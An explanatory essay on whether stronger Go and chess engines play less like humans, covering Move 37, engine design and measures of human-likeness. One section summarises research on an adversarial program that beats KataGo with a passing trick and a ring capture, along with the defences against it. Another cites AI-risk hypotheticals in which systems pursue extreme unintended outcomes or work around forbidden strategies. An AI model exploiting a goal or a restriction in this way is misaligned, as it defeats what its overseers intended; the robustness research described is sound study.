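# Do stronger game-playing AI systems play less like humans?

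## The claim, the games and how the systems choose moves

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other, and a position can offer hundreds of legal moves. A computer, Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Computers took almost twenty years longer to beat a top Go player. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

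That match became as famous for AlphaGo's Move 37, in the second game, as for its result. Hassabis (2026), who heads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. He presents it as a sign that the program could go beyond copying human experts and find new strategies.

Many people have generalised from moves like this one, usually claiming that as game-playing systems got stronger, their play moved further from human habits, and that greater capability therefore widens the range of options a system considers. Researchers can check the trend by comparing the systems' moves with human ones. Even if the trend is real, it could have a different cause, such as a change in what the systems learned from.

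The pattern may be real and general, so that any sufficiently capable system, in science or business as much as in Go, will choose options that people would pass over. It may instead be real but limited to closed domains with exact objectives, where fixed rules define every legal action and the score measures precisely what people want, such as winning the game. Or there may be no steady drift away from human play, and a few famous moves may have created the impression of one.

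### How a program chooses a move

Programs cannot follow every line of play in Go to the end of the game, because there are too many possible positions (10 to the power of 170, according to Hassabis). Game-playing programs instead look some way ahead and then estimate which player has the better position. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on such programs, traces this pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

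The older way of combining the two is minimax. The program builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Plaat explains that programmers in this tradition insisted on trying every move because a deep attack can start with one that looks harmless.

Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that analyses positions and picks moves), belongs to this family. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version worked. It scored a position by adding up weighted handcrafted features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The sum was crude but very fast to compute. Alpha-beta pruning let the program skip branches that were provably worse than another line, and further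 rules of thumb cut branches that were unlikely to matter. Stockfish therefore did not examine every position within its search depth, though it came much closer than its later rivals.

Those rivals descend from AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a simpler form of the method, AlphaGo Zero. Given a position, a neural network produces a policy, which assigns each legal move a probability of being played, and a value estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. The policy's probabilities, computed before any search, serve as the prior, which guides which moves the search explores first.

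The tree search then runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step favoring moves with a good average value so far, a high prior and few earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average value of every move along the path. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. When it plays for maximum strength, it picks the move with the most visits.

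Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy gives one move a prior probability of 60 per cent, another 10 per cent and a third 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the early simulations go to the 60 per cent move. If its average value falls as the search finds good replies to it, visits shift to the 10 per cent move, and the program may well play a move that its policy ranked low. The 0.1 per cent move may get hardly any visits, however good it is. The program can therefore play a move that no human expected either because the policy favoured it from the start or because the search overruled the policy. Looking ahead in that position produces the surprise only in the second case.

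Self-play, or training a system on games against itself, blurs this distinction over time. AlphaGo Zero began with random network weights and used search to choose every move in its training games. Training then moved the network's policy closer to the search's visit counts and its value estimate closer to the actual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. A move that took a long search to find early in training can later be the policy's top-ranked move.

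The designers also deliberately pushed the search away from its prior. In the training games, they replaced a quarter of the prior at the current position with random noise, so that any legal move might be tried. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept this method in his own program, KataGo, to discover unexpected moves, but notes that the moves noise brings up are bad the vast majority of the time. Engineers can produce as much unusual play as they like by adding noise. The difficult part is telling the rare good move from the rest, which the program does using the search and the value estimate.

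DeepMind next built AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against the 2016 Stockfish and lost none. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and concentrated on promising lines. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that this is arguably the more "human-like" way to search.

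These figures count against a literal version of the claim. The stronger program examined roughly one position for every 900 that its opponent examined, so its strength did not come from considering a larger number of options. If greater capability widens anything here, it is the variety of moves that a program seriously considers and finally plays, which can be wide even when the program searches very little.

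### From AlphaGo to the current engines

An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts results. A side rated 200 points higher should win about 75 per cent of the time. For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

| System | Elo rating | Human games in training | Best-known result |
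|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes, as a starting point | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The policy network in AlphaGo Fan first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Lee learned in much the same way. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm but began from human games and kept some handcrafted inputs, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules.

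Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, so it played the move its policy rated highest. It scored 3,055, a little below the complete AlphaGo Fan system. The same network with search scored more than 2,100 points higher, so much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from looking ahead during the game.

The four versions of AlphaGo differ in much more than strength. When Silver and colleagues tested network designs separately, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaGo Master, was also trained without human games. If AlphaGo Zero's moves turn out to be less human than AlphaGo Lee's, the reason could be its greater strength or the lack of human games in its training, and comparing the versions is not enough to tell which.

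The ratings also need careful interpretation, because programs that play mostly against related programs can get inflated ratings. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation to tie the scale to human play. Above the level of those players, the scale is based on games between programs.

KataGo is the best-documented successor in Go. It started from random play with no human games, and Wu's main training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020, and its public site now lists more than 106 million training games. In late summer 2026 the project moved its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The maintainers publish Elo ratings but caution that these may be mildly inflated, since the networks play only other KataGo networks. The ratings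 are not comparable with the AlphaGo figures.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours for the deciding game, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The handicap gave him an initial lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. Even with this handicap, he lost the first game badly after an early move he had not expected, according to the Korean report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026).

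Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is AlphaZero's closest successor in chess. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes it as a reconstruction of AlphaZero's methods with distributed training, and dates Leela's switch to transformers to 2022. *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur* (Jung, 2026), a post on a German chess forum, relays an announcement by Leela's researchers that the same network design reached the state of the art both at playing strong chess without search and at predicting human moves. Whether such a network plays like a person seems to depend less on its design than on what it learns to imitate.

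Stockfish has since overtaken AlphaZero, which had beaten it. The Stockfish developers rate version 11 at 150 Elo points above the version that lost to AlphaZero. Version 12 added a small, fast neural network to the evaluation and gained about 130 points, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The engine still relies on enormous searches. The Stockfish team says version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. Version 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 more points.

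The two families are no longer separate, however. For version 19, the Stockfish developers trained the evaluation on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network. In 2016, Stockfish's evaluation reflected human ideas even without training on human games, because people had written its features by hand. Today, much of the evaluation comes from a program that learned through self-play. Old and new versions of Stockfish therefore differ in the source of their evaluation as well as in strength, which makes them hard to compare for the same reason as AlphaGo's versions.

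### Where the games enter arguments about AI risk

Three terms from the literature on AI risk explain why people outside the games world care about any of this.

Edge instantiation is the worry that the option scoring highest on a stated goal will be an extreme one that whoever set the goal did not intend. In the standard example, from *Edge instantiation*, an article on the research site Alignment Forum, a system whose goal is to make humans smile fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

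Nearest unblocked strategy is the worry that if people forbid a system from using one unwanted strategy, it will use the most similar one they haven't forbidden. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, from the same site, gives the example of an AI whose task is to make people happy. People bar it from giving them heroin, so it finds another chemical with much the same effect.

The bounded-search objection is that real systems examine few options, mostly ordinary ones, and so will not reach the extremes. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a version of this objection, arguing that a great many possible systems could make some goal much more likely without searching for novel ways to achieve it.

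Game systems look like a counterexample to that reply. AlphaGo's search was bounded, and Hassabis stresses that it considered only the most promising paths. It first learned which moves were plausible from human experts, yet it still played Move 37. A small search that starts from ordinary options can evidently end on one that experts would have dismissed. *Edge instantiation* also assumes that more advanced agents search larger spaces of solutions than people do, so solutions that once looked normal may start to look extreme.

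In an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that if a person thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the sensible conclusion is that the person misjudged X or Y. That is sound advice about Go, at least in ordinary positions, where a strong program's record supports it. It works because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. *Nearest unblocked strategy* itself treats chess as an exception for this reason, because a program can hold an exact definition of a won position and nobody has to keep patching the goal. A strange move by AlphaGo is an unusual way to get the result its makers wanted. It counts against the idea that bounded search stays close to ordinary options, but a smiley-face universe would also require a badly stated goal, which Go does not have.

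## Famous unusual moves and what explains them

### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone diagonally next to a lone white one on the right side of the board. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an opponent's stone towards the edge. They usually play it on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which seemed to give Lee territory instead of limiting him. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retrospective by the Go school Go Magic, explains that this went against players' basic instincts.

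The timing of move 37 was also strange. Metz (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, wrote that AlphaGo seemed to be abandoning a group of stones on the lower half of the board, and that Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. A viewer recalled in *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought it was an input error. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, told Metz that the move was "not a human move" and kept calling it beautiful. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said this move convinced him it was creative, according to a remark quoted in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

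*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written the same day as the game, lists two moves before move 37 that also broke with custom. At move 13 AlphaGo played at the top of the board, whereas professionals would have extended at the bottom first. At move 15 it threatened to cut two white stones apart, which players usually save for much later. Kierulf thinks the shoulder hit at move 37 helped make these earlier moves work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

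Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It did not describe the calculation, but the figure probably came from AlphaGo's policy network. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, called that network's preferences "human-like" in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. If the figure did come from the network, AlphaGo played Move 37 because its search favored the move despite the low probability the network gave it.

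The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it applies to one particular move and a Go position has many moves that are about as unlikely. Suppose that in every position 100 of the legal moves have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. A human would then play one of those moves about once in every 100 turns, or roughly once a game. Two games later, Lee played a move to which Google gave the same odds. The estimate may also be unreliable for such rare moves. The network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*, but that is little evidence that it could distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

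Later engines rate Move 37 as good but not extraordinary. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. Wu, KataGo's main developer, says in the LessWrong discussion that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25 per cent, which is 2,500 times Google's estimate. He adds that the evaluation barely changes over Move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good.

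This is hard to reconcile with the account of Hassabis, who calls the move decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. A stone can prove useful later without having decided the game, and Wu's figures are better evidence because they compare the move with its alternatives. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, who didn't credit Move 37 with the win either and blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes in overtime.

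Wu also doubts that deep search explains the move. He argues that the lines that follow it are fairly simple, and that the hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will be valuable over the next 50 to 100 moves, which is too far ahead for people or programs to calculate. Move 37 is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo won by searching further than people do. AlphaGo seems instead to have judged fairly ordinary continuations better than people do.

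### The 3-3 invasion and AlphaZero's chess

AlphaGo also surprised players by invading the 3-3 point in the opening. This point is on the third line from both edges of a corner, and a player can invade there to take a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. Players had long considered this a poor idea in the opening because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows that AlphaGo began the usual sequence but skipped some of its exchanges. This left its corner slightly less secure, but the opponent gained only moderate influence, and AlphaGo could finish the sequence later. The early invasion had seemed poor partly because of how people continued after it. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried AlphaGo's version in an official game.

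In another game that Baker and Fan describe, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which leads to defeat according to a Go proverb. The stones gained only four points of territory and strengthened White's position, but they also kept White's stones separated. AlphaGo then eroded White's influence from both sides until it had a winning advantage.

AlphaZero's best-known habit in chess was pushing a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, towards an opposing king on that side. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that it often pushed the pawn as far as the sixth rank to restrict the king's movement. AlphaZero also became known for long-term sacrifices, giving up pawns or pieces with no quick way of winning the material back.

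AlphaZero's way of evaluating positions may explain both habits. Human beginners learn fixed values for the pieces, much like those in the 2016 Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, but AlphaZero's design included no such values. Strong human players also make long-term sacrifices. AlphaZero differed in how readily it made them, though stories about individual games are poor evidence of how often it did so.

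### Four causes of odd-looking moves

People who cite Move 37 usually mean that the program judged the move's value better than humans did. Much of the evidence from Go fits this explanation. In the LessWrong discussion, Wu says modern programs are far better than people in "smooth" positions, where many plausible moves involve small trade-offs. In these positions, they often suggest moves that professionals might not consider and that are very slightly better on average. Programs are weaker at sharp tactics that require exact calculation, and top professionals can still occasionally outcalculate them. Wu also says that the networks' initial move choices are frequently wrong, and that the search then filters out the blunders.

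A different objective can produce strange moves too. AlphaGo's value network predicted the chance of winning, not the margin. The match rules gave White 7.5 extra points for moving second, which ruled out draws, and counted a win by half a point the same as a win by 40. Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and can choose between a move with a 95 per cent chance of winning by about 20 points and a move with a 97 per cent chance of winning by about 2. It chooses the second, giving up about 18 points for a higher chance of winning.

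Human players also want to win, but they keep track of points because a bigger lead is usually safer. AlphaGo's play in a won game can look like a series of small mistakes to someone counting points. Go Magic describes AlphaGo's preference for safe wins over large ones in the match against Fan Hui and at the end of the first game against Lee. Wu designed KataGo to value the score as well as the result, which discourages giving up points once the game is decided. Two equally strong engines can therefore look more or less human in the endgame because their designers chose different objectives.

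Some odd moves are plain errors. In game four, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead when Lee played move 78, which had the same 1 in 10,000 estimate as Move 37. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, more poor moves followed, and Lee won. Redmond called move 78 brilliant that day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day he was convinced it didn't actually work. According to Go Magic, analysis with today's engines supports his second opinion and still puts AlphaGo comfortably ahead after the move.

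The low estimate may help explain the collapse. Maddison said in the University of Toronto interview that AlphaGo itself had produced the 1 in 10,000 figure and had not anticipated the move. With a prior that low, AlphaGo had probably run few simulations of the move before it was played. That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo could still search for a reply afterward. The day after the game, DeepMind's team was still trying to work out what had gone wrong.

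Even experts watching live could not always tell whether an unusual move was a mistake or a discovery. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 in game five was a mistake like the one in game four. Hassabis's official report mentions an early move in game five, perhaps the same one, that looked like a mistake but could have been "a creative and effective new move".

Finally, an odd move may be no better and no worse than the usual one. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan comments on a game in which Black made an unusual approach to a corner before setting up a standard opening. Two leading professionals told him that the exchange was unusual but lost nothing. KataGo Books, a collection of computer analyses of Go on very small boards, includes a position on a 7 by 7 board where two moves are equally good under Japanese rules. When several moves are tied, small quirks of the network or the search can decide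 which one the program plays, so it will sometimes depart from human habit without playing any better. This may partly explain Move 37, given Wu's remark that AlphaGo had other moves about as good.

A stronger engine can often separate these causes after the game. If it rates the odd move clearly above the move a human would have played, the program probably judged the position better. If it rates them equal, the choice made no difference. If the odd move lowers the expected score but not the chance of winning, the program was protecting its lead. If the move lowers the chance of winning, it was probably an error. This method is only as reliable as the stronger engine, which can also misjudge positions.

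### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best evidence of such blind spots comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a separate Go program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It started with random network weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the attacker had no access to the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the researchers switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search longer.

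Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker then passed too, while it was ahead on points under the computer rules KataGo was using. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing was harmless, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

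They next trained an attacker against the patched KataGo, with about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker ran 600 simulations per move and kept winning even when KataGo ran far more.

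| KataGo's simulations per move | Version | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

Longer search made KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount made it unbeatable. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. At 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

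The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but most human amateurs beat the attacker, so its wins cannot come from general skill at Go. Its moves were very different from those a good human player would choose because its training rewarded beating KataGo in particular. A program that is weak at the game overall can therefore play very unusually because it was trained for a narrow objective.

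People could also copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other top Go programs. The attacking program did less well against superhuman programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

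In December 2022 the KataGo project began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network running 32 simulations per move. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against that network at 4,096 simulations, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. It still relied on rings, in a slightly different form. The attack took more compute to train because of the defence, and Wang and colleagues think much more defensive training might make it impractical.

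KataGo probably has this weakness because it seldom met such rings in games against itself. Self-play tends to reveal the weaknesses that a program's own style of play can exploit, and a strong player has little reason to try a plan that loses to amateurs. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, describes blind spots for unusual shapes as a general weakness of modern Go programs. A program can evidently be superhuman in the positions that come up in training and still play incompetently in very different ones. Some of the differences between how engines and people play are therefore mistakes that people would not make.

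### What match reports leave out

Famous moves make a poor sample because people selected them for being surprising. According to the official reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, games three, four and five of the Lee match lasted 176, 180 and 280 moves. AlphaGo played half of these, 318 in all. The reports and the commentators they quote single out only two of AlphaGo's moves by number, move 79 in game four and move 48 in game five, both because they looked like mistakes.

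There are signs that many of the other 316 moves were routine. Baker and Fan, whose article showcases AlphaGo's innovations, note that AlphaGo knew the standard corner sequences from its training on human games and usually followed them. Go Magic describes AlphaGo's earlier play against Fan Hui as recognisably human, with familiar openings and conservative defensive shapes. Neither source counts moves, so we can't tell from them what share of AlphaGo's play was unusual, or whether that share was larger than in a game between two professionals.

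Results also influence which moves become famous. Commentators had reason to reconsider their first verdict on Move 37 because AlphaGo won the game and then the match. When a weak program plays an equally odd move and loses, people attribute the move to the program's weakness and forget it. Even if strong and weak programs played odd moves equally often, most of the famous ones would come from strong programs.

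These stories also don't compare weaker and stronger versions of a program in the same positions, which a claim about growing strength requires. And they depend on what experts expected at the time. Redmond moved the stone in 2016 because the shape looked wrong to him, but a professional who has since spent years studying with KataGo might leave it where it was.

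## How to measure distance from human play

To find out whether stronger programs play less like people, researchers have to score every move, including the routine ones. They mostly use four measures, which can give different results for the same engine.

### Match rate

The simplest measure is the match rate. Researchers take positions from human games, let the engine pick a move in each, and count how often it picks the move the human played:

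match rate = positions where the engine's first choice is the human's move ÷ all positions

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) calculated match rates in chess separately for nine bands of player ratings, with about 500,000 positions in each. The calculation needs only game records and an engine. Its weakness is that an engine scores zero for a position whether it plays the second most popular human move or a move no person would consider.

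### Surprisal

Surprisal makes that distinction. It relies on a human model, a network trained to predict which move a human of a given level would play:

surprisal = −log₂(probability that the human model gives the move)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a move's probability adds one bit. A move that people choose half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a move that they choose a quarter of the time has 2. Google's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for Move 37 is equivalent to 13.3 bits.

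Suppose engines A, B and C each play the most common human move in half of all positions, and people choose that move 50 per cent of the time. The engines differ only in what they play in the other half.

| Engine | Human probability of its other moves | Match with the human favourite | Expected match with moves people actually played | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 35% | 1.7 bits |
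| B | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 3.8 bits |
| C | 0.01% | 50% | 25.0% | 7.1 bits |

If the match rate counts agreement with the most common human move, all three engines get the same score. Researchers usually count agreement with the move that one particular person played, which separates A from B but barely separates B from C. This is because the expected match rate is the average human probability of the engine's moves, and a move with a probability of 1 per cent adds almost as little to that average as one with a probability of 0.01 per cent.

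An engine's surprisal means little without a human figure for comparison. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested a recent model of human play on chess players of widely varying levels. The players' moves averaged about 1.6 bits, assuming Carlson used natural logarithms, as is usual. The figures for strong amateur and professional Go players were 2.1 to 2.4 bits. Engine A, at 1.7 bits, would therefore look about as typical as a human chess player. An engine that always played the move the model rated most likely would score only 1 bit in the example, which could make it more predictable than real people.

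Averages can also hide rare moves like the ones that made AlphaGo famous. If 99 moves average 1.6 bits and the hundredth is as unlikely for a human as Move 37, the average rises only to about 1.7. Counting the moves with a human probability below, say, 1 per cent, alongside the average, would show them.

Surprisal doesn't measure quality, so a random blunder can score as high as a strong new move. It also depends on the model of human play, which may be poor for the strongest players, the natural people to compare with a superhuman engine. In one middlegame position, Carlson raised the model's rating setting for both players to 3200, and the probability of the top move fell from 65 to 27 per cent. That would raise the surprisal of a single move from 0.6 to 1.9 bits. Carlson attributes the drop to a shortage of training games by players rated above 2600.

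Some human habits show up only across several moves. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) therefore also measured the distance between consecutive Go moves. Correcting KataGo's human model for this distance made its play more human-like.

### Divergence between two policies

Suppose people split evenly between two corners in a Go opening. One engine always chooses the left corner, and another also splits evenly. Both engines have an expected match rate of 50 per cent and an average surprisal of 1 bit, though only the second reproduces the variety of human play.

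To tell them apart, researchers compare whole policies. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to move a:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all moves of P(a) × log₂(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

With the engine as P and the humans as Q, the divergence is 1 bit for the engine that always goes left and zero for the one that splits evenly. If the humans are P instead, the divergence for the first engine is infinite, because people sometimes choose the right corner and the engine never does. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses both orders for different search methods, so two reported "KL" figures may not measure the same thing.

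The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities. It compares each policy with M, the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

This measure is 0.31 bits for the engine that always goes left, and it can never exceed 1 bit. Beheim (2025) used it in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* to track how the distribution of human opening moves changed from one period to the next.

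Divergence penalises an engine for playing consistently, even if it always plays the move people choose most often. If people choose that move half the time, the divergence is 1 bit. For any engine that never varies its move in a position, D(engine‖human) is the surprisal of that move under the human distribution. The divergence also depends on what researchers treat as the engine's policy, which could be either each move's share of the search's visits or the one move the program finally plays.

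### Novelty relative to a game database

Chess players call a previously unseen move a novelty. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, applied the idea to professional Go:

novel move = the first move t for which no earlier game in the database begins with the same t moves

Counting novel moves needs no human model, but novelty is very common. Shin and colleagues found that more than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and that 99 per cent of opening sequences were new by move 21. Almost every professional game is therefore unprecedented within its first 21 moves, usually without anyone playing a strange move. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, studied 3.4 million games and found that chess positions also seldom recur once each side has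 made eight to ten moves.

The result also depends on the database, because a larger one contains more move sequences and so the first novel move comes later even if players are just as inventive. Two sequences that reach the same position through a different move order count as different, and the measure does not cover anything after the first novel move.

People can judge novelty by ideas instead of move sequences, but these judgments are partly subjective. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* acknowledges this for chess, where a new concept may be closely related to a familiar one, such as sacrificing material.

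### How much disagreement is normal

The highest match rate that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found for Leela was 46 per cent. A network they trained to imitate players of the level being tested matched only 52.9 per cent of the same players' moves, about seven points more than Leela, so a failure to match doesn't by itself show that a move is unlike human play.

Newer imitators do somewhat better. The best model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) matches 57.1 per cent of moves in online chess, and Carlson's reaches 68 per cent for the strongest players. In Go, the imitators that Jacob and colleagues and Carlson tested match between 52 and 59 per cent of moves.

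A perfect model would not reach 100 per cent either. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. Suppose people choose among four moves with probabilities of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent. The best possible predictor always names the most common move and is right half the time. Two people choosing independently would agree only 34 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A good model of human play can therefore match people's moves more often than people match each other's.

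There is little direct data on how often two strong players choose the same move. The closest figure comes from *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014). Huang, a 6-dan player (a high amateur rank), tried to predict experts' moves in randomly chosen positions and got 52 per cent right, give or take 5.8 points. The team's network got 55 per cent. Huang's result is from one person on what must have been a small sample, and predicting other people's moves is not quite the same as choosing his own.

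When strong players don't choose the move that a model of human play ranks first, they usually choose another of its top five. Carlson used such a model to rank about 1.6 million moves by chess players rated above 2500. The players chose the model's first move 62 per cent of the time, its second 18 per cent and its third to fifth 15 per cent. Less than 5 per cent of their moves ranked lower. An engine whose mismatches are spread in the same way departs from the model's first choice much as strong humans do.

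Carlson ran Stockfish at two search depths on about 90,000 positions, and it picked the same best move in only 67.8 per cent of them. A mismatch between an engine's move and a person's is therefore much less surprising.

### What distorts the comparison

Forced moves, such as a necessary recapture, hide differences between players because nearly any competent human or engine will make them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that match rates rose for all their models as the gap between the best and second-best moves widened. Suppose 30 per cent of positions are forced and two engines match every human move there. If they match 40 and 20 per cent of the remaining moves, their overall match rates are 58 and 44 per cent, so a 20-point difference on unforced moves becomes a 14-point difference overall.

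Positions with several equally good moves have the opposite effect. Lappo and colleagues describe a well-known chess opening in which, by the eleventh turn, players have many continuations of roughly equal strength. If an engine and a human choose different ones, the mismatch shows at most a difference in preference. Monroe and colleagues note that such positions keep the maximum accuracy well below 100 per cent, even for a network trained to predict Leela's moves. Researchers can reduce both distortions by grouping positions by how much the choice of move matters and reporting results for each group.

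Memorised openings complicate the measurement because players may be repeating moves from memory. In Carlson's data, 34.6 per cent of test moves from the first few turns repeated a move the same player had made in the same position in the training games, compared with only 0.7 per cent after each side's tenth turn. Many researchers therefore discard the opening. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drop the first five moves by each side, whereas Monroe and colleagues drop the first ten, according to Carlson, so their match rates are not strictly comparable. Discarding the opening can also remove moves that depart from human play. A similar rule in Go would throw out many of the early 3-3 invasions that surprised players in AlphaGo's games.

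The choice of reference population may matter most. KataGo's human model can imitate amateurs of a chosen rank or professionals from a chosen year, as far back as 1800, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*. That choice could change the answer, because some openings that were common in Japan for hundreds of years have almost disappeared from modern play, as Beheim shows. If professionals played a move 1 per cent of the time in 2015 and 25 per cent in 2020 (invented figures), its surprisal would fall from 6.6 bits to 2 even if the engine's play stayed the same.

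The players used as a human reference may not be human. Carlson found that 76 to 98 per cent of the raw data from online players rated above 3000 came from accounts that belonged to engines or had been flagged for rule-breaking, including cheating. A researcher who did not remove these accounts would largely be comparing engines with other engines.

### Departing from humans and departing further

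Measuring one engine, however accurately, shows only whether that engine plays differently from humans. To test whether an engine moves further from human play with each gain in strength, researchers have to compare several versions of it with the same human players.

An engine can play differently from humans at every level of strength without becoming less human-like as it improves. Suppose three successively stronger versions of a program match 30, 38 and 46 per cent of human moves, while a good model of human play matches 57 per cent. All three differ from people, but the stronger versions are closer. If the match rate then stayed at 46 per cent through several large gains in strength, the engine would still differ from people, but the claim that stronger systems play less like humans would still fail on this measure.

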